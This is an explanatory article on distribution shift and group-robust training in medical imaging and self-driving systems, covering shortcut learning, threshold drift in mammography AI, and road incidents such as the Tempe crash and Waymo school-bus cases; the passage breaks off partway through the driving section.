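# Distribution Shift in Medical Imaging and Self-Driving: Where Models Fail and What Group-Robust Training Can Fix

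## Distribution shift in imaging and driving models: the basic ideas

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it processes in use. A hospital that buys software for reading X-rays often has different scanners, patients and labelling habits from the hospitals that supplied the training images. A driving system trained on dry streets may later encounter heavy fog, or a country whose drivers treat pedestrians differently. Some models stay accurate under such changes and others fail badly, and a buyer can seldom predict which from a single accuracy figure. Much of the research on fixing these failures concerns group-robust training, a family of methods that try to raise accuracy on the kinds of cases a model handles worst. Whether these methods help depends a good deal on what has changed.

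### What the models learn

An imaging classifier takes an image x and returns a score for a label y, such as "melanoma". *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the task as estimating P(y|x), the probability of the label given the image. Developers collect labelled images and adjust a neural network's internal numbers until its scores fit the labels, rather than writing rules for what a melanoma looks like.

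The labels may come from a biopsy, a radiologist's drawing or software that searches written reports, and the model learns to reproduce the labels that process produces. Castro and colleagues point out that a model trained on hand-drawn outlines of brain tumours learns to draw as the annotators did, which is not quite the same as finding the tumour's true edge. In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) give a cruder example, in which software can label a follow-up scan as negative because the report omits a finding that everyone already knows about.

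A driving system has more to learn than an imaging model, and the traditional design splits the work into modules. *Multi-Agent Autonomous Driving Systems with Large Language Models* (2025) describes these modules. Perception locates the cars, pedestrians and obstacles around the vehicle, prediction estimates where they will move, and planning uses both to choose a safe and comfortable path. Learned perception typically depends on images in which people have marked the objects, and learned prediction on recordings of real traffic. An end-to-end system instead uses one network to turn sensor data into driving actions, and trains the whole network for the final driving task.

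The simplest way to train such a network is to have it imitate people. PilotNet, an early example in the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), learned from human demonstrations to turn camera images into steering commands. A driving system trained this way can cause its own distribution shift, even in the area where it was trained. If the car drifts from the path a human would have taken, it views the road from a position that is rare in the training data, so its next output may be worse. Guan and colleagues describe these errors compounding until the car leaves its route or hits something. Image classifiers don't have this problem, because a mistake on one scan has no effect on the next.

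Many current systems fall between the two designs. The system described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) passes training signals through the whole model but keeps explicit objects and road elements as intermediate outputs, and a separate layer checks each proposed path. Tesla has replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture, though Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the usual contrast between the companies is exaggerated. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, but Waymo has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells the alternative. In all of these designs, each learned part depends on the examples it was trained on.

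### What ordinary training promises

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given n training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), it looks for the model f with the lowest average loss,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output departs from the label. Every training case carries the same weight, so a type of case that makes up 1% of the data contributes 1% of the terms in the sum. The formula also contains nothing but training cases. To get from a low loss on those to a low loss in use, one has to assume that new cases come independently from the same distribution, the "i.i.d." assumption (independent and identically distributed). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, also call it the closed-world assumption.

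Data from conditions represented in the training set are in-distribution, and data from other conditions are out-of-distribution (OOD). Developers commonly test a model on a random portion of the pool that supplied its training data. This measures only in-distribution performance, which is why Varoquaux and Cheplygina insist that test data match the population on which the model will run.

A model's performance is no longer guaranteed outside its training distribution. Castro and colleagues write that it can be "arbitrarily poor" if training and test data may differ in any way. This is a reason to test a model under a shift, but the shift doesn't by itself show that the model will fail. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with realistic shifts and found substantially lower performance out of distribution on every one. But they had chosen those datasets because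 performance dropped, and left out several others in which the shift did no appreciable harm, including a test of object recognition for driving across different locations.

### Three things that can change

The joint distribution of images and labels factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct labels, P(y|x), stays the same. Castro and colleagues describe a tumour model trained on images from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner and then used in clinics with conventional 1.5-tesla machines. (They call this acquisition shift and distinguish it from a change in the patients themselves, whereas *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) classes changes in scanners, protocols and patient populations all as covariate shift.) In driving, Hodge and colleagues give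 the example of a vision model trained on daytime data and used at night. Shifts can also be smaller. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compared road-test data from week to week and found more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in and temporary changes to the road.

In a *change in prevalence*, P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays fixed. The disease looks the same but is rarer or more common, as when a model trained on a research collection with equal numbers of patients and healthy controls goes into routine use. Machine-learning researchers call this label shift or target shift. In driving, the label may be a steering angle. Angles in the Udacity driving dataset cluster around zero because cars mostly go straight. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) simulated label shift by cutting the share of near-straight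 driving and adding sharp turns. Driving on a winding mountain road would shift the angles in the same way.

In concept shift, the relation between input and label, P(y|x), changes, so the same input should get a different label. Two hospitals may grade the same scan differently because their annotation policies differ. Castro and colleagues see no clear technical fix for this and expect that someone may have to relabel part of the data. In driving, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving*, list pedestrian priority, tolerance of traffic violations and honking among the differences between countries. A car with the same view of a person waiting at the kerb may need to stop in one place and drive on in another. According to *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), most related work deals instead with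 perception under changes of weather, light and sensors.

Real shifts tend to combine several kinds of change. Hodge and colleagues classify an American car imported to Britain as a case of covariate shift because vehicles, weather and road layout differ, but driving on the left also changes which action is correct. In *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022), a skin model moved from clinics in the United States to others in Australia and New Zealand, and the equipment, patients, disease rates and season all changed together.

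Ullrich and colleagues think that, for driving, noticing a shift matters more than classifying it, because nobody can observe the full process that generates the data. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) takes the opposite view, because some methods that correct for a new scanner fail when the prevalence has changed. The second view seems right for anyone who has to repair a model rather than just stop using it.

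### The same model at two prevalences

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model finds, and specificity is the share of healthy people it identifies as healthy. Both depend on the operating threshold, the score above which a result counts as positive. A lower threshold detects more disease but also produces more false alarms. Varoquaux and Cheplygina argue that the health benefit of detection should determine this trade-off.

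The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A high AUC does not guarantee good performance at any particular threshold. If a new scanner raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would stay the same, but false alarms at the old threshold could multiply.

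Take a model with sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, and apply it to 10,000 people at each of two prevalences.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| True positive findings | 900 | 90 |
| Healthy people | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| False positive findings | 900 | 990 |
| Share of positive findings that are true | 50% | 8.3% |

The model is the same in both columns, and its accuracy is 90% in each. But the odds of disease before anyone looks at the image fall from 1:9 to 1:99, a factor of 11. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a positive finding is correct fall by the same factor, from 1:1 to 1:11. A radiologist used to half the alerts being correct would now find eleven false alerts for each true one.

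Probabilities that matched the old population are likewise too high for the new one. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which used 30 medical image classification tasks, reports that calibration (the match between predicted and observed probabilities), the decision rule and the reported scores can all go wrong when prevalence changes.

The arithmetic holds sensitivity fixed, so it may overstate how well a model performs in practice. A screening population may have earlier and milder disease than patients whom a doctor has already referred, which may lower sensitivity. Varoquaux and Cheplygina use the term spectrum bias for a cohort that does not represent the range of patients and symptoms.

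### New places and new proportions

A different way of sorting shifts asks where the new data come from. Koh and colleagues treat a dataset as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or regions:

P_train = Σ q_d^train P_d and P_test = Σ q_d^test P_d,

where P_d is the distribution within domain d and q_d is that domain's share of the data.

In domain shift, the test data come from a domain that is absent from the training data. One of the *WILDS* datasets, for example, contains tissue slides from five hospitals, and the model trains on slides from some of them and is tested on slides from another. In subpopulation shift, the training data include every test domain, but in different proportions. Researchers usually measure average error on the new domain for domain shift, and the largest error across domains for subpopulation shift. On a satellite-image task, Koh and colleagues report that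 a model trained on images from both the Americas and Africa had 55.3% accuracy on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa. Some researchers use "domain shift" for any change in distribution.

The distinction between the two kinds of shift can blur, as when a hospital supplied only a handful of training images. It matters because a training method can give extra weight to a hospital that contributed 2% of the images, but not to one that contributed none. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst-performing group, therefore addresses subpopulation shift directly. At a new hospital it can help only indirectly, for instance if it stops the model from relying on a feature that is no longer predictive there.

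Such a feature, called a shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. One example is a chest drain in an X-ray of a collapsed lung. Varoquaux and Cheplygina also mention dermatologists' markings beside skin lesions. Suppose most malignant lesions in a training set have a marking and most benign ones do not. A group is a subset of the data defined by an attribute, a label or both. Here, marking and label together define four groups: marked malignant, unmarked malignant, marked benign and unmarked benign lesions. A model that relies on the marking does well on average but badly on unmarked malignant lesions. Its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group it handles worst, reveals this problem, but measuring it requires a record of which lesions are marked. When the dataset's labels do not identify the subgroup on which a model fails,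 the problem is called hidden stratification.

A close counterpart in driving is causal confusion, which *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes as tying driving behaviour to incidental factors instead of its real causes. For example, a network that imitates human drivers might learn to stay still because the car is already still rather than because the light is red.

### The operational design domain

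Driving companies formally state a system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is meant to operate, including places, road types, speeds, weather and times of day. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) for California covers all speed limits, all hours, rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. Others have set much narrower limits. As of March 2025, the Mercedes-Benz entry in California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) allowed daytime driving on certain freeways at up to 40 mph, without heavy fog or snowstorms.

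An ODD describes the conditions a system is meant to handle, but the training data may not cover all of them. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD, so the detector is not required to read it. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD but may still be out-of-distribution for the model if the training data included too few examples for the model to learn it.

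### Why averages mislead

If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate but detects no cases. Accuracy also counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up as equal errors, though no clinic treats them as equal. Driving metrics have the same problem. Researchers often score a planned path by its average distance from the path a human driver took, which counts a half-metre error in an empty lane the same as a half-metre error towards a cyclist. Guan and colleagues consider such scores limited evidence of safety because they often don't capture whether a system can avoid collisions or recover from its own mistakes.

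Errors also cluster in rare conditions. A detector might miss 0.5% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and 20% in a condition that makes up 1% of the data. Its overall miss rate would be about 0.7%, which looks excellent, and halving the misses in the rare condition would lower that rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. Ordinary training minimizes average error, so it puts little weight on fixing those misses.

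At a large enough scale, rare conditions occur regularly. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes "one in a million" events that its cars handle every week, as one would expect of a fleet that drives millions of miles a week. A clinic sees fewer cases, but its unusual patients are no less ill than the rest. Varoquaux and Cheplygina note that publications on medical imaging do not always report who the patients were. Without that information, a reader cannot break down average performance even by age or sex.

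## Medical imaging models that failed at new hospitals, scanners and clinics

The best evidence of failure comes from studies that test one model both on new patients from the hospitals that supplied its training images and on patients from elsewhere. Researchers call testing on data from an institution that supplied no training data external validation. On external data, a model may rank patients less well, which lowers the AUC, or its scores may shift so that the old operating threshold is no longer suitable. A new threshold can correct for shifted scores but not for poor ranking.

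### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's patient care network. They trained neural networks of the same kind to detect pneumonia, using NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing.

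| Training hospitals | AUC on new patients from the training hospitals | AUC at outside hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

The AUC was significantly lower at outside hospitals in three of the five comparisons. The two exceptions were the single-hospital models tested in Indiana, but these results are weak evidence because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH model's AUC there runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which is compatible with either no fall or a fall of 0.1.

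The model trained on both hospitals seems to have lost the most in Indiana because its AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set overstated how well it read lungs. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH images. Ignoring the X-rays and ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gave an AUC of 0.861 on that test set. This worked because in roughly three-quarters of pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, the ill patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH. When Zech and colleagues tested the same model on one hospital at a time, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the single-hospital models. Its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was therefore no worse than its results at the hospitals it was trained on.

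A network can exploit the difference in prevalence only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. The small metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left or right differed between hospitals, but most other regions of the image were also enough to identify the source.

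The researchers then tested whether the difference in prevalence was the cause. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With a rate of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence that the imbalance inflated the score on the training hospitals. It is less certain that it lowered the score in Indiana, since the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

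The Mount Sinai patients probably were sicker, since most of their images came from portable machines, which hospitals use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. But some of the difference in prevalence came from labelling. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The label therefore meant something slightly different at each hospital, which is a form of concept shift.

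A model trained and used at a single hospital can also have this problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Zech and colleagues later learned that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could predict it more accurately by recognising the machine.

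### Hospital signatures in pathology slides

Pathology slides carry even more traces of where they came from. A laboratory preserves the tissue, slices it, stains it with two dyes and scans it, and each step varies between hospitals. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) examined six types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large archive of slides from many hospitals that researchers often use to train and test pathology models. A network could identify the hospital behind a slide with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network given only clinical facts about the patients reached an average of 0.623, so differences between the patients explain little of this performance. Standard methods of evening out the stain colours left the AUC above 0.85 for every cancer.

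A network's features can reveal which hospital a slide came from without the network being trained to identify hospitals. *Biased data, biased AI* tested the internal features of two networks with the same architecture on 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained on non-medical pictures identified the hospital with 70% accuracy, and features from a network trained to classify cancers on TCGA slides did so with more than 86% accuracy.

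This can inflate a model's reported accuracy if slides from the same hospital are used for both training and testing. In ordinary threefold cross-validation, developers divide the slides into three parts, train on two, test on the third and then rotate. Slides from the same hospital end up in all three parts. Howard and colleagues compared this method, for 58 features including tumour grade, gene mutations and survival, with a split in which no hospital appeared in both training and testing. The AUC was 0.069 lower on average under the second split, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.042 to a loss of 0.291. Of the 56 features that had looked predictable under the ordinary split, 20 were no longer detectable.

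Predictions of features clearly tied to how the tissue looks, such as tumour grade and subtype, mostly held up. So did predictions of some genetic features, including BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer, which earlier models had also predicted accurately in outside data. But the AUC for predicting an ALK gene rearrangement in lung adenocarcinoma fell from 0.637 to 0.417, which is worse than guessing, and the AUC for predicting a patient's genetic ancestry from a breast tumour fell from 0.798 to 0.507.

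The ancestry result suggests how such a model could go wrong for a particular patient. Most patients at the University of Chicago had African ancestry, unlike at the other hospitals that contributed breast slides. Models trained on other Chicago slides misclassified Chicago patients of European ancestry as African more often than models trained without any Chicago slides. Only three of the 20 patients in this check had European ancestry, so it illustrates the mechanism but is too small to measure the size of the effect.

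Howard and colleagues give reasons why staining may not account for the whole average fall. Some mutations were so rare that chance could have moved their scores, and the stricter split divided the cases unevenly for a few features. A real biological association that occurs at only one hospital would also disappear under that split. Still, when they added an artificial stain to slides from a single hospital, the stain dominated a real biological difference between the tumours. The Camelyon17 benchmark tests pathology models for the same weakness by holding out whole hospitals.

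### COVID-19 detectors

The pneumonia models could predict pneumonia better by recognising the hospital, because the disease was more common at one than at the other. Many early COVID-19 detectors were trained on images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another. The source of an image therefore completely determined its label, and a model could use any consistent difference between the collections to predict it.

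*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt COVID-19 detectors of this kind. The positive images were 408 X-rays from an online collection drawn from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images came from the NIH. The models did well on new images from these collections but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. The team then trained models on the Spanish images, expecting a smaller drop on outside data because the positive and negative cases came from the same region. These models also did well on their own data and poorly on outside data. The Spanish negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

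The researchers also tested simpler models and found the same gap, so the size of the network did not explain it. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so the published images might have shown more obvious disease.

They also edited X-rays to see what the models responded to. In one test, they swapped the left-right markers between an infected patient's X-ray and an uninfected patient's. Putting the infected patient's marker on the uninfected patient's X-ray multiplied the model's odds of COVID-19 by about a million, and the opposite swap divided the odds by nearly 300. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and at most four had a larger effect. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where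 they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the odds sharply.

A test at a new hospital may not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the training hospitals. If these features differ between infected and uninfected patients at both places, a model can use them and still pass the test. Zech and colleagues had raised a similar concern about portable machines, which hospitals tend to use for sicker patients. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Their experiments give fairly direct evidence that half the performance was lost at new hospitals, but they don't measure how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts that work everywhere.

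These models probably did little direct harm. DeGrave told Diagnostic Imaging, in *Shortcuts are bad even for AI*, that clinics were unlikely to have used them because doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with laboratory tests. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a review that found no potential for clinical use in any of 62 published studies on machine learning for COVID-19.

Better data collection can remove at least some of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that respond to one image property at a time. In COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, these networks could separate positive from negative cases by sharpness and contrast. They couldn't do so in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though those datasets may still contain other shortcuts.

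### Breast screening and thresholds that stop fitting

The research models above mostly failed at ranking patients, or had never ranked them as well as their developers thought. For commercial breast-screening products, the best documented problem is the threshold. Screening programmes call back women with suspicious mammograms for further tests (recall for assessment). A product usually gives each mammogram a score, and the programme has to set the threshold.

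In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) ran an AI algorithm on three years of mammograms from a regional screening programme in the United Kingdom. After a software upgrade to the mammography equipment, the share of women the algorithm would have recalled for assessment roughly tripled. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version. With those thresholds, the algorithm would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers the programme had found (91.4%) and 47 of 138 interval cancers (34.1%), which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds.

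A software upgrade can have this effect because radiologists and models work from processed images, not the detector's raw output. *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers* (Hickman, Gomes and colleagues, 2025) explains that each manufacturer processes the raw image with its own algorithms before a radiologist sees it. The British screening programme doesn't routinely keep the raw images, because storage costs too much. A change in processing can therefore alter every image a model receives, even when the patients and detector stay the same.

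Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran ProFound AI, a commercial product with European certification, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The mammograms were taken in 2022 and 2023 on three models of machine. The researchers first chose the single threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity across all the machines, then the best threshold for each machine separately.

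| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Cancers, including interval cancers | 74 | 21 | 35 |
| Median score of all mammograms (0–100) | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Flagged at the common threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at the common threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
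| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Sensitivity of the radiologists | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% |

With the common threshold, the product flagged Siemens mammograms at nearly five times the rate of Philips ones. On the Philips machine, it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found. Separate thresholds cut the share of women flagged across the programme from 18.6% to 12.7% without reducing overall sensitivity. On Siemens and GE machines, the product then detected about as many cancers as two radiologists had found.

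The Philips results improved too, but eight of those 33 cancers remained below the threshold. Blum and colleagues still consider the performance on this machine poor after the adjustment, and suggest that a programme may have to stop using AI on some devices. That would mean the product ranks mammograms poorly on this machine, in addition to having the wrong threshold. The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The product flagged a smaller share of women on the Philips machine than on the others, so a lower threshold would have caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms. With only 35 cancers, the confidence interval for the sensitivity of 77.1% also runs from about 60% to 90%. And the researchers chose the thresholds and measured their performance on the same mammograms, which tends to inflate the results for every machine.

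Blum and colleagues suspect that the scores differed because the product was trained on too few Philips images, though they also mention image processing and patient positioning as possible causes. An executive at iCAD, the company behind the product, told the researchers that its training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but the company has not published the details. The licence covered all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known that the scores differed so much.

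Such differences can also mislead a radiologist who looks at the score while reading. The median score for a cancer that the programme had found was 75 on the Siemens machine and 28 on the Philips. A radiologist used to Siemens images could easily take a score of 28 as reassuring.

Even when the machines stay the same, a model can perform differently than expected if its threshold was set on an unrepresentative group of patients. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) set the thresholds of three AI systems using only invasive cancers or only in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue. They then applied those thresholds to a representative population. Depending on the system and the cancers used, the false positive rate ranged from 8.9% below the expected level to 41.8% above it.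 The detection rate varied much less, from 4.4% below to 9.3% above. One of the three systems was less sensitive to the choice of cancers than the others, so the result for one product is a poor guide to how another will behave.

Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models show failures of both discrimination and calibration. The AUC of the model trained at Mount Sinai fell moderately at NIH, by 0.085. But its calibration slope there was 0.047, where 1 would mean that predicted and observed probabilities rise together. A large rise in the predicted risk of pneumonia therefore corresponded to a tiny rise in the actual risk. A hospital that relied on the predicted probabilities would have fared much worse than the AUC suggests.

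### Photographs that the system would not grade

A model can also fail in a clinic by giving no answer. Screening programmes look for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina from diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used Google's system for this task. The system rejected poor-quality photographs, so some patients got no result.

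Earlier accuracy tests could not have predicted how often images would be rejected in clinics. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) validated Google's algorithm on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them gradable. Excluding unusable images is reasonable when comparing an algorithm with human graders, but in a clinic each rejected photograph means another attempt or a referral. The Swiss mammography study had a similar gap because Blum and colleagues had to exclude 4,256 examinations from a site whose machine was incompatible with the product until September 2023.

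The rejections result from distribution shift, but they don't show that the model's grades were wrong. A system that rejects a blurred image may be safer than one that grades it anyway. The older procedure wasn't uniform either. Beede and colleagues report that a nurse assessed each photograph before sending it to an ophthalmologist, and that nurses varied in how well they could judge the images.

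*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a larger prospective study in the Thai programme, had more encouraging results. Between December 2018 and March 2020, a deep-learning system graded photographs while patients were still at the clinic, and retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. Among 7,651 patients, the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening retinopathy. In total, 2,412 patients (31.5%) were referred, for reasons that included disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight. The two Thai studies are compatible because a system can grade usable photographs accurately and still create extra work when the photographs are bad.

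### How large the fall usually is

Few studies allow a direct estimate of how models perform at new sites, because few researchers have tested their models on external data. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022), a systematic review of deep-learning papers from 2015 to 2019, included 535 papers, of which 77 reported external validation. The median paper used data from 460 patients, and 98% of the papers were retrospective.

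The situation had not improved much a few years later. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) found only six eligible studies from 2022 onwards that reported both internal and external performance. All six were retrospective, and most of the evidence concerned CT and MRI. Overall, the review found that models generalised poorly, but the tasks and measures differed too much to calculate an average fall in performance.

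In Zech and colleagues' five comparisons, the AUC fell by between 0.025 and 0.116, and the largest fall came from the inflated score of the model trained on both hospitals. Howard and colleagues found an average fall of 0.069. A fall of 0.05 to 0.1 is unsurprising for a research model, though this range is based on only two studies, both of which were looking for the problem. Neither gives a reliable estimate for a commercial product.

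Varoquaux and Cheplygina compiled 478 studies that used machine learning to diagnose Alzheimer's disease from brain images, and found that studies with more subjects tended to report lower accuracy. Larger studies usually include a wider range of patients and are closer to ordinary practice, so a model that scores well on a small, uniform sample may do worse on the next one simply because it is more varied.

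Some fields show no such fall. *Performance and Clinical Utility of Deep Learning* (2026), a meta-analysis of systems that detect age-related macular degeneration in photographs of the retina, found an average sensitivity of 0.91 in nine studies with external validation and 0.90 in five without. Specificity was 0.94 and 0.91, respectively. The studies tested different models, so the comparison can't show that any one model kept its accuracy when it moved, but it is evidence against the idea that external tests always give much worse results. Zech and colleagues note that a model can do better on outside data, for instance if the outside images have cleaner labels. But averages can hide a lot of variation. In earlier work on retinal disease that Zech and colleagues cite, the AUC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983 across outside datasets.

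The best evidence against such failures in products comes from breast screening. *Advances in Breast Cancer Diagnostics* (2026), a review, cites a prospective trial and a randomised one as evidence that double reading with AI support is non-inferior to ordinary double reading, meaning no worse than it by more than a preset margin. AI support also substantially reduced radiologists' workload. These trials are better evidence than a retrospective simulation on whether AI can work in a screening programme. They are less informative about a move to different equipment because, as Blum and colleagues point out, most studies in this area have used one site and one manufacturer's machine.

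Some retrospective studies cover several manufacturers, but they have limits too. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* (Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2023) tested a product on several makes of machine, but according to Blum and colleagues, its training data had included those same machines. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) simulated the use of AI as one of the two readers on 275,900 mammograms. Blum and colleagues cite it as further evidence for setting thresholds by device. If a screening programme buys a successfully trialled product but uses a different machine from the one in the trial, it therefore still needs to check the threshold on its own mammograms, even if the licence covers its machine.

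## Self-driving failures on public roads

A model that reads scans returns a score for a doctor to act on, but a driving system has to act itself, so it can fail even after it has correctly identified what is on the road. If a driverless car passes a stopped school bus, its software may have missed the bus or its flashing lights, or it may have detected both and driven on because of a faulty rule or because nobody trained it for that situation. Only the first case is plainly a perception failure, which distribution shift can cause. Training on more pictures of school buses won't help a car that already detects the bus and its lights.

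Official documents help identify which kind of failure occurred in several recent cases. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, publishes a report when a manufacturer conducts a safety recall, the formal correction of a defect. For Waymo's driverless taxis, a recall usually means a software update. The manufacturer writes the report, so the causes given are Waymo's own diagnoses. Waymo's reports on the cases below also don't describe its training data, so even when a car failed to recognise something, attributing the failure to distribution shift is an inference.

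### The Tempe crash of 2018

The best-known early case involved both kinds of failure. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

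The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its label for her switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and the label affected the path it predicted. The software treated an object labelled "other" as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would probably follow its lane. Each time the label changed, it also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was walking across the road. Uber had not designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

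The software did not identify an imminent collision until about 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to keep the car from reacting violently to false alarms, and this delay used up most of the remaining time. The human operator was supposed to intervene but was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

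The changing labels were a recognition failure, and the training data may well have contained few people wheeling bicycles across dark roads. But the software lost her earlier positions and delayed because it was designed that way. If it had kept those positions, it could have predicted that she would cross the car's path even without a consistent label for her.

### School buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street towards a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its whole left side, passing near students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after seeing a media report of the incident. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency considered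 it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

More cases soon emerged in Texas. In an email to Waymo titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) cited 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo would stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off students, as the district had requested.

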